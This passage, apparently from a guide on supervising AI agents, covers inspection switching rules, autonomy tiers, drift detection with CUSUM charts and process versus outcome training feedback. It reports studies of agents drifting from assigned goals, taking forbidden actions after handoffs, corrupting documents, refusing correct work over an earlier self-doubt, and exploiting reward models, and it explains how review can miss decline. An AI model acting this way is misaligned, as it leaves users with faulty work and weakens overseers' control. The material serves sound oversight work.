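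That guarantee no longer holds when reviewers miss errors. If they catch only 40% of errors, an agent with a 10% error rate appears to have a 4% rate. Under the plan, they then review 46% of its work instead of 96%, and 8.2% of all items go out with an error.

The plan also works better at high volumes. Mayureesawan found in simulations that the long-run formula is a very good approximation for runs of at least 2,000 items. At five reports a week, a team would need almost eight years to produce 2,000 data extractions, and at least ten weeks to get the first 50 clean ones. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to how the plan would perform for such a team.

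### Switching rules in ISO 2859-1

The best-known rules for adjusting inspection to a supplier's record are in ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (third edition, 2026). An inspector draws a random sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. Inspection starts at the normal level. Tightened inspection makes acceptance harder, and reduced inspection uses a smaller sample.

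| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | The inspector rejects two lots out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | Normal | The inspector accepts five lots in a row |
| Tightened | No further sampling | The inspector rejects five lots while on tightened inspection |
| Normal | Reduced | The switching score reaches 30, production is steady and the responsible authority approves |
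| Reduced | Normal | The inspector rejects one lot, production becomes irregular, or other conditions call for it |

SQC Online's chart *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* and Instron's software manual *Acceptance Sampling* both list these thresholds. The chart doesn't list an edition of the standard, so anyone applying the new edition should check the numbers against it. In the simplest plans, which tolerate at most one defective item per sample, each accepted lot adds two points to the switching score and a rejected lot resets it to zero, so reduced inspection requires 15 accepted lots in a row.

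ISO's 1995 guide gives an invented example with samples of 50 items. Under normal inspection, a lot passes with up to two seriously defective items. Lots 38 and 40 fail, so inspection tightens and the limit drops to one. Lot 41 has two seriously defective items and fails, although it would have passed under normal inspection. Lot 42 also fails, but after the next five pass, normal inspection resumes with lot 48. Less serious defects have separate limits, and their inspection level changes independently. A team could likewise keep separate records of an agent's wrong figures and formatting mistakes, so that a long run of tidy formatting doesn't reduce scrutiny of its figures.

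The thresholds don't transfer well to small samples. Suppose the team treats each week's five data extractions as a lot, reviews two of them and accepts the lot if both are correct. Fifteen accepted lots provide only 30 clean reviews. An agent with a 5% error rate has a 21% chance of passing all 30, while an agent with a 1% error rate has a 74% chance. After 15 weeks, the team still couldn't rule out a 10% error rate.

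The structure of the rules is more useful. ISO makes the move to stricter inspection automatic but lets the responsible authority decide whether to reduce inspection. *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard, also requires someone to correct the cause of the defects before tightened inspection can end. For an agent, this could mean rewriting the faulty inclusion rule before the team counts any more clean reports.

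The new edition adds a further step, skip-lot inspection, in which some randomly chosen lots from a producer with consistently good quality go unchecked. John Vandenbemden, who chairs the standards committee of the quality association ASQ, notes that the revised switching rules also cover internal suppliers, which pass products from one process to another (Vandenbemden, in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*). An agent that hands extracted data to an in-house analyst is in much the same position.

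The standard is partly meant to put pressure on the producer. Its final draft, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), describes this pressure as economic and psychological. It may influence the company that supplies an agent, as the threat of a random inspection may, but not an agent that can't anticipate reviews.

### Autonomy tiers that an agent can gain and lose

An autonomy tier sets how independently an agent may work and when its work is reviewed. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes giving an agent a separate tier for each skill. For example, the research agent might check citations on its own while a person still approves every list of screened papers.

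| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Watch how people work, without producing anything | Allows it to start drafting after a set number of sessions |
| Sandbox | Produce isolated drafts | Reviews every output before it takes effect |
| Draft | Produce outputs intended for use | Approves each output before it has outside effects |
| Autonomous | Carry out the skill under continuous monitoring | Steps in only when there is an exception |

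The system measures the correction rate, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct, over successive windows of N outputs. After the sandbox stage begins, promotion to the next tier requires all of the following:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- It is no higher than a fixed limit.
- If the team has a validated automatic scorer, a set share of the outputs reaches an acceptable score.
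- A person explicitly authorises the promotion.

Demotion is automatic when the agent's correction rate exceeds a second limit or its inputs look too unfamiliar. To regain the tier, the agent has to meet the promotion conditions again and get a new authorisation. ISO has the same asymmetry, which makes sense because the extra reviews after a wrong demotion do less harm than the errors that get through after a wrong promotion.

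The first condition is a mistake if teams apply it literally. An agent that needed no corrections three windows ago can't improve on zero, so it can't be promoted at that check. Suppose each window contains 50 outputs, the limit is 2% and the team has no scorer. An agent with a constant correction rate of 1% meets the conditions at any one check 27% of the time, and an agent with a rate of 5% meets them 22% of the time, so the rule hardly distinguishes between them. If the first condition required a rate "no higher" instead of "lower", the figures would be 73% and 26%. Without the first condition, they would be 91% and 28%, so nearly all of the rule's ability to separate the two agents comes from the limit on the correction rate.

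Weber and Taneja haven't tested the promotion rule. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with one language model producing answers and another scoring them from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.717 when the system could only look things up in an expert's material, and 0.957 after it had turned that material into guidance on method and style. When the topics changed, the average fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. The paper reports no confidence intervals, and the scores were taken before any human check. Even 60 outputs without an error would only support an upper bound of about 5% on the error rate.

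The general principle has wide support. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part in the consensus that came out of a scientific exchange on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. Its guidance on agents recommends graduated autonomy, which means that organisations can relax approval requirements once an agent has shown that it is reliable. Developers are advised to adjust the level of autonomy using performance data instead of setting it permanently. But the guidance gives no numbers for this, and the contributors acknowledge that governance lags behind the way organisations grant and adjust autonomy. Teams still have to choose their own limits, and the formulas above are a better starting point than intuition.

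### What users do in practice

Users of Claude Code relax their supervision over time, though they don't follow a promotion rule. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, the share of sessions with full automatic approval roughly doubled by the time users reached 750 sessions, while interruptions rose to about 9% of turns.

It is hard to know how much of this is a response to the agent's record. Some users may have changed a default setting they never liked. The figures on automatic approval also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let the agent run.

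Interruptions are also a poor measure of errors. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they corrected the agent or gave it missing context in about 3% of turns.

Anthropic's data on its own staff are more informative because they include success rates. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Inattention alone would not explain the higher success rate. But better models or changes in the tasks could explain both trends, so the figures don't show that fewer interventions caused the improvement or would be safe elsewhere.

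Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be true on average, but a higher success rate doesn't limit the harm from rare errors. Users also seem to supervise agents least on complex tasks, where the agents probably have the shortest track record. On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

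### Few corrections can mean an inattentive reviewer

Correction rates are as ambiguous as the rejection rates for plans and commands, because they are roughly the agent's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' detection rate (pq). A 2% correction rate could mean a 2.2% error rate with 90% detection, or an error rate of about 15% with 13.6% detection. If reviewers gradually stop checking, the correction rate falls and the agent appears to improve.

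Weber and Taneja recognise this problem and recommend seeded checks, which provide an estimate of q for the 3/(nq) bound. The team should use the cautious end of that estimate. In the earlier example with 20 planted errors, the cautious end was 48%, so 300 clean reviews would support a bound of about 2%, not 1%. A team that has never measured q has no usable bound, however long its record is.

### A record may not transfer to new tasks or models

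Suppose 280 of the 300 clean reviews were of reports on familiar topics and only 20 on unfamiliar ones. The overall bound on the error rate is 1%, but the 20 reviews alone allow a rate of 14% on unfamiliar topics. If the team gives the agent harder work because it is now more independent, the overall record will be misleading when the team relies on it. Tiers for each skill help if the team defines the skills narrowly enough to separate easy work from hard.

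A new model raises the same problem for every skill at once. ISO intends its rules for a series of lots from one producer using one process, and applies them separately to each process. By that logic, a change of model, tools or instructions starts a new record. Providers don't always announce model changes. Bhardwaj describes a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday but only 71% by Wednesday, after the provider has updated the model without notice.

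Discarding the whole record after every update would be excessive, since successive models probably share many strengths and weaknesses. Bayesian updating lets the team give old reviews less weight instead. After 300 clean stages, the counts in the earlier example would be 1 and 319, and the estimated error rate 0.3%. If the team decides that old reviews are worth a tenth of new ones, the 300 become 30, and the estimate returns to 2%. The choice of a tenth is a judgment, but it is explicit, and the team can revise it after seeing how the new model performs.

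While the new model's record is short, the team can temporarily do more reviews. The 1995 ISO guide suggests inspecting everything for a period when production starts or when there are no past records. An option that takes less work is to have the new model redo old reports whose errors the team already knows.

### Rare disasters leave no record

An agent that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in each report has a 97% chance of completing 300 reports without one. Its record would then look the same as that of an agent that never causes disasters. To show that the risk is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 reports without a disaster, which would take 115 years at five a week.

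After 300 clean reports, the team still can't rule out a 1% risk of disaster per report. If a disaster would cost a million dollars, the expected loss could be as high as $10,000 per report, which is more than most reports are worth. The true risk may be far lower, but 300 reports aren't enough to establish that.

No realistic number of clean reports would justify dropping approval for sending confidential files or deleting data. ISO has a special provision for critical classes of defect, and a team can likewise exclude these actions from any reduction in supervision. The team can also avoid relying on the agent's record by limiting what the agent can do. For example, an agent without access to the only copy of the raw data can't delete it. The team can also count near misses, such as attempts to attach the wrong file that the approval step blocked, because they are more common than disasters.

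### Fewer reviews produce less evidence

Once a team relaxes its reviews, it gathers evidence about the agent more slowly. Under Dodge's plan with f = 0.1, a team that produces five reports a week reviews one data extraction every two weeks. Collecting another 60 reviews would take more than two years, and the agent's underlying model would probably have changed several times by then.

The problem is worse in the autonomous tier of the Digital Apprentice, where people step in only for exceptions. They can't correct the many outputs they don't look at, so the correction rate falls even if the agent's work stays the same. Automatic demotion depends on that rate, so without some random reviews or a reliable automatic scorer, an agent could get worse and keep its tier. A user who approves everything automatically and never checks the results collects no evidence.

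A team can prevent this by setting the minimum number of reviews it needs and calculating the audit fraction from that. To bound the yearly error rate at 5%, it needs 60 reviews that find no errors, which is about one report in four if it produces 250 a year, or one in 40 if it produces 2,500. Small teams therefore can't reduce the fraction they review as much as large teams can, even when their agents are equally good.

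## How to detect that an agent has become worse

A team that reviews only a small share of its agent's work may not notice for months that the work has got worse. When the team does start to find more errors, the cause may be harder questions from clients or stricter reviewers rather than a worse agent.

Drift is a lasting decline in an agent's work relative to a stated reference, so one bad report isn't drift. The reference matters because four different problems are called drift, and each involves a comparison with a different reference.

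| Problem | Reference | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent departs from its goal during one long task | The client's original request | Give a fresh copy of the agent the request and the last approved deliverable, without the run's history, and compare its next steps | Restart from the last approved deliverable with a fresh record |
| A document or dataset decays over repeated edits | The last approved version | Compare everything that the edits should have left alone | Restore that version and redo the edits |
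| Results decline across tasks after a change of model, tools or inputs | Results before the change | Rerun the same fixed tasks, changing back one component at a time | Undo the change, or review the agent as if it were new |
| Reviewers change their standards | Their own earlier verdicts | Mix old deliverables with new ones and have reviewers grade them without dates | Update the written criteria, regrade past work and leave the agent alone |

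If audits show more errors, it makes sense to start with the last test, because a change in standards would distort all the other results. Suppose reviewers once rejected two of 100 deliverables and now reject eight of the same 100. The agent can't have caused that difference. The reviewers may have become stricter or more attentive, and seeded checks can help distinguish these explanations, since more attentive reviewers should also find more of the planted errors.

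If the old work gets the same verdicts as before, the team can rerun its fixed tasks. Worse results suggest a problem with the model, tools or instructions. If the results are no worse, the cause is more likely to be a change in what clients ask for, or a problem that appears only in long runs. The first two tests in the table can then show whether the agent strayed from its goal or damaged its files during a run.

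Weber and Taneja make a similar distinction in their scheme for autonomy tiers. If the agent has regressed, they restore an earlier version and review it more often. If the expert it learned from now works differently, the agent needs new examples. If the evaluation criteria have changed, they revise the criteria and rescore past results.

### Departure from the goal during one task

An agent can stay as accurate as before while pursuing the wrong goal, so *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats goal drift separately from a loss of accuracy. To measure goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that pushed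 it towards a competing goal, such as profit, but never explicitly told it to switch. Every stock served one goal or the other, so the researchers could tell from the agent's purchases which goal it was pursuing.

The drift score measures how far the share of the budget invested in the right stocks falls below the share in a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Each condition used 20 random seeds. When the instructions only stated the goal, agents ended with scores of 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. Telling the agent that this was its only goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

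Agents had more trouble returning to a goal after working on something else. In a second set of runs, they had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to an end, then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of history, but in the hardest conditions it didn't sell all the wrong stocks it already held.

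All four models drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying wrong ones. The equivalent in the research report would be an agent that goes back to collecting studies of staff turnover but leaves the productivity studies it gathered by mistake in the dataset. A reviewer who looks only at the newest work would miss those studies.

The length of the history doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the agents drifted much less. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies replaced. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

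Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund simulation with seven newer model configurations, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several of them continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the experiments. The takeovers under pressure all continued the same drifted run, so the results might differ with another.

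So switching to a better model halfway through a task may not be enough if the new model inherits the old record. Changing the goal mid-run is also risky. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the instructions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. If a client decides to ask about productivity after all, the agent should probably start a new run.

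A reviewer has to compare the agent's work with the request, because an agent can identify the right goal without fully acting on it. Several models did this in the 2026 experiment, typically by investing new money correctly but keeping the old stocks. Asking the agent what its goal is would be a quick check, and the answers matched the measured drift well in the 2025 experiment, but the 2026 results give less reason to rely on it.

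When an agent starts afresh, its new record may lack something important. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studied handoffs in which one agent had established a condition that should have stopped the next from acting. The receiving agents recognised the obstacle in only 6.2% of cases and took a forbidden action in 85.2%. With the full condition restored, they recognised it in 99.2% of cases and took no forbidden actions. So the fresh agent needs a list of open restrictions, such as "don't use this paper until its author confirms the figures", as well as the request and the approved deliverable. The harness can cause the same loss without a handoff if it compresses the agent's earlier record to save space. *The Horizon Gap* names this compression as one cause of goal drift.

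As an alternative to restarting, *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a separate agent to watch the run and steer it back towards its goal, without changing the models that do the work.

An agent's own notes can also mislead it, even with recent models. In one example from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), an agent had set two stock limits correctly, but in an earlier note it had questioned them and asked for a warehouse check it couldn't do. GPT-5.6 Sol then refused to hand over the correct work as complete. Claude Sonnet 5 kept the limits but closed part of the workflow too early, and Hy3 left everything intact. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, but it is another reason to carry over approved deliverables without the running notes.

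### Corruption over repeated edits

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much of a document survives when a model edits it repeatedly. They used real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and Python code. Each edit came with an instruction that reversed it. For example, a model first split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back in date order. A perfect model would have returned the original ledger.

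The researchers ran ten such pairs in sequence, or 20 edits, starting a new session for each edit. Ordinary software then compared the result with the original, using rules written for each field. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowered the score a lot, but writing it as 0.2 kilograms had no effect. The table shows the average score out of 100 for some of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
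|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost an average of 25% of the content. The averages decline smoothly, but in individual runs most rounds left the document nearly intact and then a single round did serious damage. Rounds that lost at least ten points account for about 80% of the total loss. With GPT-5.4, 14% of runs had such a failure in the first pair of edits, and 55% had one by the tenth. A reviewer who checked only the first pair would miss most of the failures.

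Simple checks would also miss many of these errors. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a row count can reveal, but the frontier models mostly changed content without deleting it. In the research report, the cleaned table could still have all 200 rows but contain wrong turnover figures. The reviewer needs to compare values with the approved version, and software can do most of this if the agent's instructions list the columns that should stay the same.

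Long documents and irrelevant files made the damage worse. GPT-5.4's final score was 59.9 with documents of about 10,000 tokens. Removing unrelated files raised its main score from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving four GPT models tools for running code and editing files lowered their final scores by about six points on average.

These figures probably overstate the damage in a well-designed system. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from the laboratory that did the study, calls the benchmark a stress test and says that the simple tools don't represent production systems, which can verify each edit. It also reports an average loss of under 1% in Python. The benchmark leaves out edits that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so it provides little evidence about routine data cleaning.

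The models are also no longer current. The score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so today's models probably lose less. But there are signs that the problem persists. *WordEval* (November 2026) tested eight agent systems on edits in Microsoft Word, and even the strongest did worse when a task combined several edits. It used artificial documents and a different measure, so its results can't be used to update the table.

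A team can also prevent much of this damage. *RevGuard* (2026) treats each edit as a transaction against a named version of the document. Before the edit, a contract lists the files the agent may change, how much it may change, and the exact fragments it must keep. The agent can preview and undo its edit, but it can't loosen the contract to make the edit pass. For the research report, the contract for formatting the table could protect every number in the table.

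### The cumulative sum chart

Decline across tasks is harder to see than a damaged table, because even a good agent makes occasional errors. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output, combines the evidence of decline from successive reviews and raises an alarm when that evidence is strong enough. Bhardwaj mentions agentrial, a testing tool for AI agents that includes a CUSUM chart.

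Suppose the agent normally makes a serious error in 2% of its deliverables, and the team wants to know if the rate rises to 8%. The score S starts at zero. After each review,

S = max(0, previous S + x),

where x depends on the result:

- After an error, x = ln(0.08/0.02) = +1.386, because an error is four times as likely at the higher rate.
- After a clean review, x = ln(0.92/0.98) = −0.063, because a clean result is slightly less likely at the higher rate.

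One error therefore offsets about 22 clean reviews. The team investigates when S reaches a threshold, here ln 1000 = 6.91. The table covers a sequence of 91 reviewed deliverables, seven of which contain an error.

| Review that finds an error | Clean reviews just before it | S before the error | S after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41st | 40 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 52nd | 10 | 0.75 | 2.14 |
| 61st | 8 | 1.64 | 3.02 |
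| 67th | 5 | 2.71 | 4.09 |
| 80th | 12 | 3.33 | 4.72 |
| 85th | 4 | 4.47 | 5.85 |
| 91st | 5 | 5.54 | 6.92 |

The first 40 clean reviews leave the score at zero because it can't go any lower. After that, errors come too close together for the clean reviews to cancel them, and the seventh error pushes the score just past the threshold.

The main difference from Wald's test is that the score can't fall below zero, so old successes don't count in the agent's favour. Without this floor, 300 clean reviews would push the score down to −19, and it would take about 14 extra errors to offset them. An agent with a long good record could then get much worse before the team noticed.

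### How long detection takes when reviews are sparse

Once the error rate is 8%, each review raises the score by an average of

0.08 × 1.386 − 0.92 × 0.063 ≈ 0.053.

The score therefore takes roughly 6.91/0.053 ≈ 130 reviews to reach the threshold. If the team reviews every deliverable, that is 13 research reports. If it reviews a random 10%, the agent will have produced about 1,300 deliverables by the time the alarm goes off.

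For a team that produces five reports a week, or 50 stage deliverables, this takes 26 weeks. In that time, the agent makes about 105 serious errors instead of the usual 26, and the audits find only ten or eleven of them. If the team instead audits one finished report every two weeks, 130 reviews take five years.

If the team lowers the threshold, it will get earlier alarms but investigate more false ones. The next table gives the approximate number of reviews before an alarm when the error rate rises from 2%. Each row assumes a chart set up to detect that row's increase.

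| New error rate | Threshold ln 100 | Threshold ln 1000 | Threshold ln 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 581 | 871 | 1,161 |
| 8% | 87 | 131 | 175 |
| 20% | 15 | 23 | 31 |

With a threshold of ln 1000, false alarms for an agent that hasn't changed will be at least 1,000 reviews apart on average. Raising that minimum to 10,000 reviews adds only 44 reviews to the detection delay in the 8% row. The size of the decline affects the delay far more, since a rise to 4% takes almost seven times as long to detect as a rise to 8%.

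The guarantee is also very conservative. A closer calculation for the 8% chart, which allows for the floor and the size of the jumps, gives roughly 50,000 reviews between false alarms at a threshold of ln 1000 and 5,000 at ln 100. A small team that audits five deliverables a week would take almost two decades to do 5,000 reviews, so ln 100 seems strict enough. It would cut the delay from 26 weeks to about 17, which is still long.

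All of this assumes that reviewers find every error. If they find 40%, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 8% appears as a rise from 0.8% to 3.2%. A chart set up for those visible rates needs about 330 reviews to detect the change, or 3,300 deliverables at an audit fraction of 10%. The original chart would be nearly useless, because its score rises on average only when the visible rate is above 4.4%. If reviewers become less attentive and their detection rate falls from 80% to 20% while the error rate rises from 2% to 8%, the visible rate stays at 1.6% and the chart shows no decline.

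### Fixed tests on a schedule

A team can shorten the delay by rerunning a fixed set of test tasks with known answers, for example every month and after every change. The research team could prepare 100 tasks, ten for each stage, and investigate if the agent gets five or more wrong. An agent with a 2% error rate would fail this test about 5% of the time, and one with an 8% error rate would fail it about 91% of the time. The team could therefore detect most such declines on the day of a model change instead of half a year later. With monthly tests, it would get a false alarm less than once a year, and a second run would usually show whether the alarm was false.

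Test runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj considers a set of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each, enough to detect a ten-point drop in the success rate of any one scenario. At $5 to $15 per run, each check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Simple tasks cost far less. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost $227 in total, or about three cents each.

One way to use fewer runs is to record more than success or failure. Bhardwaj summarises each run as a behavioural fingerprint, a short list of numbers that describe, for example, which tools the agent used and how its output was structured. In one setting in his experiments, comparing fingerprints detected a change 86% of the time, while comparing pass rates never did. But a fingerprint can change without the work getting worse, since a better model may use different tools, so somebody still has to look at the results.

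Fixed tests also miss problems they weren't designed to cover. Short tests are a poor guide to long tasks: GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, but 16 points apart after twenty. A set that never changes can't show that clients have started asking harder questions. Developers who see the same tests every month may also tune the agent to pass them.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, update the tests for a food-delivery customer-service agent by rebuilding the simulated test cases from the company's latest procedures. They then freeze the cases while they compare a new version of the agent with the old one. If the research team does the same, it should run both versions on the new tests, because scores from the old tests are not comparable with scores from the new ones.

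Their results also show why a test score, such as the number of completed cases, isn't enough. After its first round of training, their model completed many more simulated cases than the untrained model it was based on, but a closer inspection of the conversations also found more confirmed failures.

### Automated scoring of every deliverable

An automated check doesn't have to be very accurate to find a decline sooner than sparse human review, because it can check every deliverable. The Jev check described earlier flagged 91.33% of faulty work and 6.67% of sound work. If the agent's error rate rises from 2% to 8%, the share of deliverables flagged rises from 8.4% to 13.4%. A CUSUM set up for those two rates would reach ln 1000 after about 480 deliverables, compared with 1,300 for a perfect human reviewer who sees 10% of the work.

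The chart can mislead if the check changes. For example, if an update or a new kind of report raised the check's false alarm rate from 6.67% to 12%, it would flag 13.6% of the work of an agent that was as good as ever. The chart couldn't distinguish this from a real decline. Running the check on old deliverables with known errors would show whether the check or the agent had changed.

Checks based on language models can also be insensitive to the errors that matter. Laban and colleagues found that general similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, explained at most 25% of the variation in their detailed document scores. Averages also hide problems. When the topics changed in Weber and Taneja's pilot, the average score barely fell, but the score for giving a clear, realistic next step was only 0.770. Keeping a separate chart for each kind of error is safer.

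The food-delivery system gives some evidence from real use. An external AI model inspects the agent's conversations around the clock, without information such as which model produced them, and a separate review checks its findings. The system then identifies whether each failure came from the model, the tools or the instructions, so that a broken tool leads to a repair rather than retraining. It also judges each conversation by the procedures in force at the time, so that a new company policy doesn't make old, correct answers look like errors.

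Over five updates, the share of conversations judged bad fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for the commercial model that the agent was meant to replace. These rates depend heavily on the AI inspector's judgment. User satisfaction, a more independent measure, went from 4.6 points below the commercial model to 1.7 points above it. The updates included retraining, so the gains can't be credited to inspection alone. Jiang and colleagues still have a person approve every release.

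### Close review after a change

If the team knows when the agent changed, it can review every deliverable for a while. Detecting a rise from 2% to 8% then takes 130 deliverables instead of 1,300, or less than three weeks instead of 26. At 20 minutes per review, this requires about 44 hours of reviewer time, which is practical after a major model change but not after every small edit to the instructions. The team could use fixed tests to decide which changes warrant full review.

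Close review doesn't help with changes the team doesn't know about, such as an unannounced model update. Recording the model version with every deliverable helps the team notice updates, if the provider reports the version. Clients' questions can also become harder so gradually that there is no date on which to start close review, so the team still depends on its random audits to detect this kind of change.

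Reviewers who know they are judging a new model may also look harder and find errors they would have missed before. The new model would then seem worse even if it weren't. The team can make the comparison fair by mixing some of the old model's deliverables into the same reviews and not telling reviewers which model produced each one.

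## Feedback that trains the agent: on which steps, and when

Developers can train an agent on reviewers' verdicts and corrections in two main ways. In imitation learning, they collect examples of good work, such as a table of extracted data that a reviewer has corrected, and adjust the model's weights to make such work more likely. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and developers adjust the weights to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely. People can't score hundreds of thousands of attempts, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts people's verdicts, and use its scores instead.

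Training labels need a different schedule from gates. They can arrive later, so a flawed report that the client has already rejected is still useful for training, though it is too late for a gate. They also suit different steps, because a gate is worth the reviewer's time if it is likely to find an error, and a label is worth it if the model would learn something. If the agent copies a turnover figure from the wrong column for the hundredth time, the reviewer still has to catch it, but another label adds little to the first 99. Reviewer mistakes also have different effects, since missing an error at a gate spoils one report, while labeling a faulty table "correct" trains the agent to produce more like it.

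### One verdict or ten

Outcome feedback on the research report gives a single verdict on the result, while process feedback gives ten verdicts, one for each stage. With only one verdict, it is hard to tell which stages to credit or blame for the result, a difficulty called the credit assignment problem.

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), shows how it arises. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, gives the calculation. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

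advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the agent writes the same report 16 times, and ten versions are sound (reward 1) and six flawed (reward 0). The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.484, so each sound report gets an advantage of +0.77 and each flawed one −1.29, which applies to every action in the report. But if errors at different stages are independent, a flawed report contains only about 1.25 faulty stages on average, so training discourages almost nine sound stages along with the faulty one. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them, which happens in 85% of groups for an agent that succeeds 1% of the time.

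Over many reports, the undeserved blame averages out, because sound stages also appear in sound reports. Suppose one way of extracting data has a 5% error rate and another has 15%, and each of the other nine stages has a 5% error rate. Then 60% of reports are error-free with the first method and 54% with the second. Detecting this difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 970 reports with each method. With a verdict on the extraction itself, about 140 with each would be enough.

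Process feedback therefore needs fewer runs but not necessarily fewer labels. Judging all ten stages of 140 reports takes 1,400 labels, while outcome feedback takes 970, one for each finished report. When software can check the result with almost no effort, outcome feedback may be the better choice even though it needs more runs.

### The early evidence from mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. Uesato and colleagues trained a DeepMind model on grade-school math problems and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answered incorrectly. Trace error is the share of correct answers in which human raters found at least one wrong reasoning step.

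The simplest outcome method trained the model on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. The simplest process method trained it on step-by-step solutions written by people. The researchers also trained reward models, which picked the best of 96 attempts at each problem. An outcome reward model learned to predict whether the final answer would be right. A step-level reward model learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

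| Training | How the system chose among attempts | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Step-level reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

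Outcome feedback was nearly as good at producing correct answers and needed only a few characters of labelling per problem, but it was worse at producing correct reasoning. One model reached the correct number of face masks for two days after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The trace error rates are uncertain, however, and the 19.8% could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to see a mistake.

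The outcome reward model also judged steps fairly well. Its scores agreed with 85% of the human step labels, but with only 77% of the outcome labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In the research report, by contrast, a wrong turnover figure can easily leave the conclusion unchanged.

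A year later, process feedback gave clearly better results on harder problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used models based on GPT-4 and collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition problems. Its step-level reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, as in the calculation for error-free reports. When the model chose among many attempts, it picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time. On recent exam questions in science and mathematics, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model.

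The two large reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test with small ones. They used the large step-level model in place of human labellers to give each small model either step labels or outcome labels on the same solutions. The small models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Both experiments tested how well a reward model picks from finished solutions. Neither used the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, and such training would reward that model for exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

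### Why DeepSeek used outcomes

That problem was one of DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding step-level reward models in January 2025. Its researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct final answers and the required format. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three problems with step-level reward models:

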